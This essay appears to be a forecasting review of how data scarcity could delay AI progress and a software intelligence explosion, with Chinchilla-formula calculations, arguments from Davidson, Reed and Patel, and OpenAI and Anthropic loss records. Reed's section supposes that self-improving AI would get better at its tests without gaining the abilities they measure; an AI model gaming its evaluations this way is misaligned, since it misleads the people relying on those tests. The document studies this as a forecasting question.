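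Developers would also find it hard to keep improving training data just by selecting better text. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and stricter filtering leaves fewer tokens, so a large model would have to train on each one more times. Further gains would increasingly have to come from text that people or models write for training. A forecaster who expects software progress to continue at its old rate is therefore assuming that synthetic and expert-written data will improve models as quickly as better filtering did.

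## How far a data penalty moves a date: a worked calculation

A data penalty is any delay or loss of progress that a forecaster allows for because data may be scarce. Lifland set his by judgement, but a forecaster can also calculate one with the Chinchilla formula. The calculation below is only an illustration. It uses pretraining loss as a stand-in for ability and leaves out reinforcement learning, images and video.

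### The same text and a hundred times the compute

Suppose developers have 300 trillion tokens of text, the central estimate of Villalobos and colleagues, and use 20 tokens per parameter. That is enough text for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and C = 6ND gives a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers can enlarge the model and the dataset together until training runs reach that size, after which they can enlarge only the model.

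A developer with a hundred times as much compute could train a model with 1,500 trillion parameters on the same text. To see what this is worth, we can look for the smaller rise in compute, k, that would reach the same loss if text were unlimited:

s × 100^(−α) + d = s × k^(−α/2) + d × k^(−β/2)

- s is the loss from limited model size, A/N^α, at the point where text runs out.
- d is the loss from limited data, B/D^β, at the same point.

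On the left side of the equation, the model grows a hundredfold and the data term is unchanged. On the right, the model and the dataset each grow by a factor of the square root of k. The unavoidable loss, E, is the same on both sides, so it cancels.

The answer depends heavily on whether the constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues or from a later replication:

| | Original constants | Replication's constants |
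|---|---|---|
| Loss from model size when text runs out (s) | 0.0135 | 0.0126 |
| Loss from limited data (d) | 0.0363 | 0.0106 |
| Loss from model size after a hundredfold rise in compute | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| Rise in compute with the same effect if text were unlimited (k) | 5.1-fold | 25-fold |
| Highest possible k, however large the model | 8.4-fold | 83-fold |

The last row is a ceiling because a bigger model can remove nearly all of the loss from model size but none of the loss from limited data. The replication's ceiling of 83 is close to the roughly hundredfold level that Villalobos and colleagues found in their simple model.

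### Why the two sets of constants differ

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the original formula. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they worked out the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots on a published chart. Their best fit leaves out five unusual runs and gives these constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

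The larger exponent on D matters most here because it makes the loss from limited data shrink faster as datasets grow. Little of that loss remains by 300 trillion tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems with the original constants. One was rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. At 300 trillion tokens, the rounded constants make the data term about 18% too large. With the unrounded constants, the hundredfold rise gives 6.4-fold instead of 5.1-fold, and the ceiling is 11.6. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the other problem: DeepMind's fitting software stopped before it reached the best answer. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed the early stop, which also explains why the reported uncertainty was so small. Uncertainty that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably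 had fewer than 500.

The replication's constants are better for a forecast. They fit the reconstructed data more closely, and they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* has since confirmed DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between model and data.

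The formula's predicted losses are less reliable than that advice. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on DeepMind's own runs and found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened. Here the gap is about seven orders of magnitude.

Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that the formula could not fit well. Each had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. The model in the worked example ends up with 0.2 tokens per parameter, so the example relies on the formula in a range where it fit poorly.

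Other work also suggests that the formula overstates the benefit of very large models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it always predicts a lower loss from a larger model, although overfitting can make the real loss rise. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues discounts surplus parameters even more steeply than repeated tokens, so however much a model is enlarged, it counts as at most about 6.3 times larger. With that limit, the hundredfold rise in compute has the effect of only about a 2.5-fold rise with the original constants and a 5.3-fold rise with the replication's, and the ceilings fall to the same values.

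### From lost compute to lost years

With the original constants, a hundredfold rise in compute does the work of a fivefold one, so the developer loses a factor of about 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. With the replication's constants, the loss is a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the yearly growth in effective compute, also in orders of magnitude, gives the delay:

| Growth in effective compute | Delay with original constants | Delay with replication's constants |
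|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 12-fold a year | 1.2 years | 7 months |

The slower rate comes from the original version of Davidson's interactive model and the faster one from Crox's 2025 update. The faster rate looks closer to current conditions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and cheaper computing and better algorithms add to that.

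A data limit of this kind causes a shorter delay when other inputs grow faster, because developers make up the lost compute sooner. A forecaster who took a three-year penalty from a model with slow growth and added it to one with fast growth would overstate the effect of the data limit.

The delay also depends on how far the milestone lies beyond the point where text runs out. The table's two columns describe milestones that need 5.1 and 25 times the compute used at that point. With the original constants, a milestone that needs eight times that compute is just below the ceiling. Reaching it with the same text would take about 85,000 times the compute, a delay of 3.7 years even at 12-fold growth. With the replication's constants, it would take 11 times the compute, a delay of about seven weeks.

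If the milestone needs ten times the compute, the original constants give no date, because the developer could add compute forever without reaching the required loss. A data limit therefore delays milestones below the ceiling, but a forecaster can't date those above it without assuming that the supply of data will grow or that models will learn more from each token.

### Repeated text and better data efficiency

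The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, which Villalobos and colleagues thought would make the stock two to five times as useful. If repetition added nothing for the largest models, the stock would be 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and text would run out at 1 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP. With training compute growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that point 1 to 2.3 years sooner.

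Suppose instead that all 300 trillion tokens were unique and that the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues held at this scale. Four passes over them would be equivalent to about 1,100 trillion new tokens. A developer could keep the model and the data in balance up to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take two years longer to reach at the same growth rate.

Even text without exact repeats may be worth less to larger models. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), the penalty for training on documents with much the same meaning rises with training compute. A stock of text worth 300 trillion tokens to one model might therefore be worth fewer to a successor trained with more compute.

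Gains in data efficiency postpone the shortage of text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measures such gains by how much more data a standard training method would need to do as well. If a new method matches a standard one given twice the data, the compute at which text runs out rises fourfold, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. In small models, the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues tested had the same effect as 2.09 times as much text. If it worked as well in the largest models, and developers weren't already using it, it would postpone the shortage by about a year.

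A single improvement like this only delays the limit. Removing it would require data efficiency to keep rising. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data must double each year when training compute grows fourfold a year, so data efficiency would have to double every year once the stock stopped growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year, and replacing that growth would require data efficiency to rise slightly faster.

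The delays so far assume that better software saves compute but no data. This is probably too pessimistic, since Ho and colleagues attributed more of past software progress to efficient use of data than to efficient use of parameters. Suppose that software makes training three times as efficient each year, with the gain split evenly between data and parameters. Data efficiency then rises 1.7-fold a year. If total effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the 1.2-year delay falls to about three months and the seven-month delay to less than one month. With the original constants, the delay for a milestone that needs eight times the compute falls from 3.7 years to four months.

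The ceiling also disappears, so every milestone has a date, but progress still slows. Far beyond the point where text runs out, useful compute grows roughly with the square of data efficiency, which in this example means about threefold a year instead of 12-fold. Delays are therefore longer for more distant milestones.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Lifland moves the date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Suppose that text runs short in mid-2028, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and coding ability follows pretraining loss. By the end of 2030, effective compute would be about 500 times what it was when text ran short, well past both ceilings. Without new data or better data efficiency, coding ability would never reach the milestone under the formula. If data efficiency rises 1.7-fold a year, the delay is 1.7 years with the original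 constants and five months with the replication's. An adjustment as small as Lifland's therefore makes sense only for someone who expects data efficiency to keep improving or developers to find other useful data, such as reinforcement learning tasks.

The example counts only the amount of text. If data quality also stopped improving, software progress would slow even before text ran out. On the rough split given earlier, a milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute would then take about eight years instead of a little under six.

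### How a compute slowdown compares

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also turn slower growth in an input into a delay, but the input is computing power. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes with a given reliability. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as developers get more compute for experiments. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates. The model then implies:

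future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moved the projected date for AI to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The delay is longer because AI has further to go to reach the 80% milestone, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. More distant milestones are also delayed more in the text example, for a similar reason.

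The dates now look late because Whitfill and colleagues started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and by April 2026 Lifland had shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months. The model also assumes that more research labour can't speed up progress without more compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth in compute cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute made a bigger difference, extending the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

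Whitfill and colleagues also provide a small test of the conversion used in the worked example, comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Meta trained all of its Llama models on the same text, so only the number of parameters changed, and the time horizon rose less than expected for the largest ones. Whitfill and colleagues then used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's compute with the compute that would have reached the same loss with a balanced amount of data. After this adjustment, a single straight-line slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. This is modest evidence that a shortage of text makes compute less effective for useful work as well as for loss. But the largest Llama model still had about 37 tokens per parameter, so the test doesn't cover a shortage as severe as the one in the example.

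If their rule also applies to a shortage of text, then during the hundredfold rise the horizon would grow at about 35% of its normal rate with the original constants and about 70% with the replication's. The real slowdown might be milder, because a shortage of new text need not hold back research on algorithms, where Forethought notes that researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

### Published and calculated shifts

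Several of the published delays in the table below have causes other than data. For example, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result, which delays the first trillion-dollar computing cluster by about five years. The calculated rows all assume effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Where a row gives two figures, the first uses the original constants and the second uses the replication's.

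| Forecast or calculation | Milestone | Shift | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 to mid-2032 | Data and unknown model errors |
| Kannegieter, 2023 | Full automation | "Years", with no figure | Data quality and access |
| Kannegieter, 2023 | Full automation | 2040 to 2045 | Less efficient parallel research |
| Davidson, September 2026 | End of a software intelligence explosion | Probably takes no more than twice as long | Data |
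| Nesov, 2025 | Second 2,000-fold rise in training compute | 2034 to about 2050 | Limits on spending |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 to 2033 | Slower growth in compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years later | Slower growth in compute |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Trillion-dollar computing cluster | About 2030 to about 2035 | Longer lead times |
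| Calculated, fixed text | Loss needing 5.1 or 25 times the compute at which text runs out | 1.2 years or 7 months | Data |
| Calculated, data efficiency rising 1.7-fold a year | The same losses | 3 months or less than 1 month | Data |
| Calculated, fixed text | Loss needing 500 times that compute | No date | Data |
| Calculated, data efficiency rising 1.7-fold a year | Loss needing 500 times that compute | 1.7 years or 5 months | Data |

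## Whether data would slow an intelligence explosion

Scarce data could affect both when AI automates AI research and how fast AI improves afterward. Some takeoff forecasts predict a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement through better software, without more computing hardware. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model left out data, concluded in a September 2026 essay for Forethought that data shortages would slow the explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

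### Three kinds of shortage

Davidson distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data:

- Quantity: a developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as coding exercises at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality: a developer needs data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard maths problems.
- Coverage: a developer needs data on skills missing from its dataset. For example, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

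He expects three overlapping phases of progress. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside data centres. In the third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the same gains | May require data on many parts of research work, if reinforcement learning generalises poorly |
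| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve beyond the best human examples | Human writing helps less once AI invents new methods |
| Wide deployment | No separate entry | No separate entry | AI learns from as little data as people do, and soon gets that data in competitive industries |

Davidson thinks data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, though he says little about that phase. If skills learned in one training environment don't carry over to other tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. That would make the explosion start later but wouldn't slow it once it began. A forecaster could therefore agree with everything Davidson says about the explosion and still predict a much later start because of data limits.

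He dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI as with only its human researchers. Because AI and humans have different strengths, he guesses that together they would supply about ten times as much research labour as the humans alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5), and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

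### Why the explosion may not need more data

AI has improved while training datasets grew exponentially, and that growth can't continue for long, let alone speed up, so a shortage of data might slow an intelligence explosion. Davidson replies that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which by his definition reduces both the data and the compute needed. That progress takes more and more experiments, which require extra compute but not extra data.

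Developers also could not use much more data during an intelligence explosion, because their hardware would stay roughly constant. Under the formula C = 6ND, a developer with fixed compute could train on a hundred times as many tokens only by making the model a hundred times smaller. Davidson does expect a large one-time increase in reinforcement learning data. A model may now take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a reward, and rewarding the steps along the way would provide much more data per task.

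This is a good argument about the quantity of data, but it doesn't show that software can keep improving without better data. Better data may account for much of software's past progress. Davidson says that if it becomes much harder to produce, forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive.

### When human examples run out

Davidson expects that at the start of the explosion, AI will work faster than people and know far more, but will need much more data to learn anything new. Current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it, and they would learn much less from the original paper alone.

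During an intelligence explosion, AI would invent new programming languages, ways of organising research, and methods as important as the transformer. There would be no human tutorials for any of these, so AI might be as good as people at using existing methods but worse than them at using the new ones. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

AI could write up its own inventions, but a model that learns so inefficiently would need more than a few papers. AI would have to produce a large, varied set of examples for each new method. Davidson adds that purely synthetic text often works less well than a mixture that includes some human writing. A company could spend time and compute producing this material or avoid unfamiliar methods, but either choice would slow its progress. He expects the problem to last until late in the intelligence explosion, when AI learns about as efficiently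 as people do.

Data quality becomes a problem when training requires better examples than the best human experts can provide. Until then, developers can filter out poor text or pay for expert work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. After that, AI has to use scarce compute to work out better examples itself.

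Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop there, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Human experts already build training environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves. He also points out that data in many areas is already close to the best human standard. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, nearing that standard probably has little effect on progress.

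He would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than the result of a model. In a November podcast, Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he still thought data shortages wouldn't stop an explosion.

### Testing the constant handicap

Davidson's claim about acceleration assumes that a data shortage makes every stage harder by roughly the same proportion. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he supposes that without a shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes everything take 50% longer, the two stages take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second stage is still four times as fast as the first.

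The arithmetic holds for any constant multiplier. If each stage would normally take q times as long as the one before, and the handicap grows by a factor of g per stage, the new ratio between stages is q × g. Progress accelerates only if that ratio is below 1. In Davidson's example q is 0.25, so the handicap would have to grow at least fourfold per stage to stop the acceleration. If q were 0.9, growth of 12% per stage would be enough.

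The size of that margin depends on a parameter called r, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Epoch AI found published estimates of r on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more detailed model, in which AI must both take over more research tasks and become more efficient at those it already does. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and Tadepalli describes progress in efficiency as "on the knife-edge". If the outcome is that close, even a slowly growing handicap could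 change it.

The data handicap might grow as AI invents new methods. The first ones will probably resemble current methods, so human textbooks and code will still help. Later ones may have much less in common with anything people have written. The handicap would then grow until the old material was useless, and acceleration could pause in the meantime. Checking AI's work may also become more expensive as tasks get longer and harder. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task already costs more to solve, although cheaper AI labour could offset this.

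Unlike a fixed percentage, a fixed delay would lengthen short stages proportionally more than long ones. If every stage required two additional months of observations from the outside world, Davidson's stages would take six and three months, and a third stage that would otherwise last a week would take more than two months. AI research may largely avoid such delays, because an AI company can watch its own models do the research, find their mistakes and write new exercises. Delays are more likely for skills that depend on factories, patients or customers.

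It would be more serious if better data stopped contributing to progress. Suppose r appears to be 1.2, but half of the past growth in software efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, came from better human data. If AI can keep improving data but needs twice the effort, each stage takes longer and r stays the same. If data can no longer be improved, the growth rate in the formula halves, r falls to 0.6, and the explosion ends. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires AI to keep finding ways to improve data, even if each improvement takes more work. This seems likely for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but less certain for research judgement.

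Davidson also considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human standard. In that case, the past trend already includes the slowdown, and progress could accelerate more than forecasters expect once AI has passed the human standard. He prefers his original account because he sees a fairly sharp difference between collecting expert knowledge and creating better data from scratch.

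One reader of the essay doubted that a meaningful explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people, arguing that good research judgement in a fast-changing field has to come from few examples. Davidson partly answers this in footnotes. Humans would keep doing the parts of research that have little data, he suggests, and without humans, AI could get by with constant testing and very long reasoning. But humans would do their parts at human speed, which would increasingly hold back the rest of the research.

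### Separating data limits from compute limits

An explosion could also fail because AI doesn't have enough compute for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses an objection from Epoch AI. If research needs both labour and compute, and one can't easily replace the other, even unlimited labour can speed up progress only so much. With a standard economic formula that gives the two equal weight, the maximum speed-up is:

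2^(−1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how easily labour can replace compute, and values closer to zero mean easier replacement. Epoch AI took −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing, which gives a maximum of about six times the current pace. Davidson thought the value for AI research was between −0.2, which gives a maximum of 32 times, and zero, which gives no limit. He tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He can therefore doubt that data would stop an explosion without expecting one.

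Compute could limit progress in another way, because some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses estimates by Gundlach and colleagues to show that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months with the historical growth in compute, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. In his September essay, Davidson wrote that a similar halving of progress would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

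By November, Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because AI companies most likely compare algorithms over a year or less, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his hypothetical example, a company appears to have become 3.3 times as efficient in a year, but only 2.5 times once he removes the benefit of larger training runs. That correction would still reduce r by about a quarter, which matters if r is only slightly above 1.

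These limits would exist even with unlimited data, but a data shortage can make them worse. When AI writes its own training examples, it uses compute that could have gone to experiments. A forecaster who adds separate delays for data and compute may therefore count part of the same delay twice.

### The case for a slower takeoff

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), published four months before Davidson's essay, Tom Reed takes the opposing view that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI that improved itself against tests in a data centre would get better at the tests without gaining the abilities they were supposed to measure.

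Reed observes that AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. Developers seem to add abilities one at a time. At Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. Reed hasn't seen good evidence that reinforcement learning generalises widely enough to make this piecemeal work unnecessary.

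Reed argues that for most jobs, AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. Code is an exception because the text is the work. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but very few records of every step someone took and the result. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better data efficiency wouldn't help, because a model can't learn from missing records.

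He doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data either, because a simulation needs a way to judge success, and AI can't reliably judge work it doesn't yet understand. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Even the best simulator can't show for certain what customers will buy before the product is on sale.

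Reed anticipates the reply that AI could invent an excellent learning algorithm in the data centre and then learn everything else on the job. He doubts that AI could tell which algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He thinks superintelligence in most fields would come through years of deployment, and that AI companies would depend on businesses that have the data.

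In Transformer, Reed extends the argument to AI research, which includes running huge computing clusters and making chips. He thinks that if every employee of the chip maker TSMC recorded and explained their work, a company would need months of recordings, its first attempt would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, describes a similar problem. Environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions need expert testers, and the supply of good ones is limited.

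In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data. He estimates that a person sees about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Developers also need hundreds of experts for each skill, and a model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times. As further evidence, he cites an estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, since competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training methods as easily.

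Patel rejects two common explanations for the gap. He argues that evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a pretrained model in our genes, because the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. Larger models can't close the gap either, because under the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold.

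However, he doesn't conclude that inefficient learning would prevent an explosion. A company can spend enormous sums teaching a model a common task and recover the cost across billions of uses. He leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently could discover how to learn more efficiently. In a passage that *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes, he suggests that AI which learns on the job might improve explosively by combining the experience of all its deployed copies. In that case, deployment would supply data that speeds up progress.

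Davidson agrees that current models generalise poorly, but says that learning algorithms generalise much better than the models they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn either game with the same algorithm. Developers designed the transformer for language and now use it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved in hunter-gatherers, yet it can learn physics. AI researchers could also develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and try it on a few real jobs before relying on it.

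This partly answers Reed, because an efficient learner doesn't need old records if it can learn while working. But the examples don't fully support Davidson's conclusion. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games and could play millions of them, while transformers usually needed a lot of data in each new field. Humans learn efficiently in new fields, but evolution tested human brains in the real world. The few real jobs in Davidson's argument would have to reveal any weakness that the digital tests missed.

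### Whether companies would share their data

After the explosion, Davidson expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as people, through some combination of better training, learning while in use, synthetic data and new methods. It would then need only a modest amount of data on each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work, they would provide more than 300 years of experience in four months. For a role that only one person performs, AI would have to learn from that person, as an apprentice does.

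Employers might refuse to provide the recordings. Many companies owe their profits to knowledge their competitors don't have, and an AI model trained on that knowledge could help those competitors. AI companies now promise business customers not to train on their data. Davidson thinks higher prices could persuade employers to share, because an AI company could earn more by using their knowledge across the whole economy than they could themselves. So it could offer them more than their expected future profits.

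In his footnotes, Davidson describes how such deals could still fail. Suppose Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the company that held out has something scarce and takes $4. That leaves the other two with $1 between them, so no two companies would want to sell without the third. If all three agreed to sell and shared the $9 equally, each would have a reason to hold out and earn $4 instead of $3. He isn't sure how realistic this is.

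Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a model on a business's data and lets only that business use it. This keeps the knowledge private, but AI learns more slowly than it would from many companies' data. Businesses might still distrust the AI company, and employees might resist training their replacements. Privacy law worries him less, since a business could train the model on its own computers, but he thinks such law could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

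Competition should weaken these objections, because once one company uses AI successfully, its rivals will find it hard to refuse. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though employers may take longer to give it that work. The guess doesn't cover public services or protected monopolies, which can refuse to use AI without losing customers.

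## What the loss records of frontier models show

The idea that usable text has already run short can be checked against pretraining loss. If leading developers had been adding compute without enough new data, their loss should have levelled off. Developers rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI released its record on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic released its own on December 4. Loss was still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it had fallen much faster in 2026 than in the three years before.

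### OpenAI's record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support his proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and base shared safety standards on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of L therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−L).

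OpenAI tested its models after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. It used its internal source code as the test text, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and kept that code out of the training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities are calculated from them.

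| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by a team that included Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report. The team fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who uses the newer rate would expect loss to fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in five or six months, while the older rate gives around three years.

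The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier rate is also an average over a very uneven period. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in all the years before the break. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's record before 2026 is therefore closer to one large step and a long plateau than to a slow, steady decline. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which did about as well as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026.

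Part of the plateau could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher. At GPT-4's level, that increase is nearly 0.05, equal to more than two years of progress at the older rate, so it could have hidden progress made in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though he noted that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

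### Was the plateau a shortage of text?

By the end of 2025, compute had been growing fast for years and OpenAI's loss had hardly moved, which would have looked like good evidence for a data limit. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could still lower the loss by training a larger model, but this doesn't rule out a data shortage, because under the Chinchilla formula a larger model reaches a somewhat lower loss even on the same text.

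Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve that shows Anthropic's loss falling over time. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Both companies can collect the same public web pages, so a general shortage of text should have held back both. Anthropic may have had better private data or learned more from the data it had, but either would mean that a developer could get around the shortage.

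METR also found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the break is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve was flatter to begin with. The companies used different test sets, so forecasters can compare the shapes of the curves but not their loss values.

Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues had calculated that at 100 times the recommended ratio, public text would run out in 2025. Loss still fell sharply in 2026. Either the largest models use a much lower ratio, or developers have found enough synthetic data, private data or improvements in data efficiency to continue. In the second case, the amount of text on the web would be a poor basis for forecasting when a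 data penalty begins.

### Catching up after a stall

A sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss much more plausibly reflects an unusually low earlier rate than a speedup in ordinary progress. Under the Chinchilla formula, each further tenfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the annual growth of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, would therefore have to increase more than sevenfold. It would have to rise from about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or 12-fold growth, to nearly eight.

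A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), makes roughly this argument in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw writes, and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its backlog of research and then do one or more larger runs with the computing power it had accumulated. This explanation doesn't require AI to have sped up the research. gw doesn't insist that it is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

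GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so the first months of OpenAI's fast decline mostly regained a level that the company had reached in early 2025, which fits this account. But GPT-4.5 was a larger pretraining run that lowered the loss, so OpenAI can't have completely failed to scale up in those two years. It may have found the model too expensive to build on.

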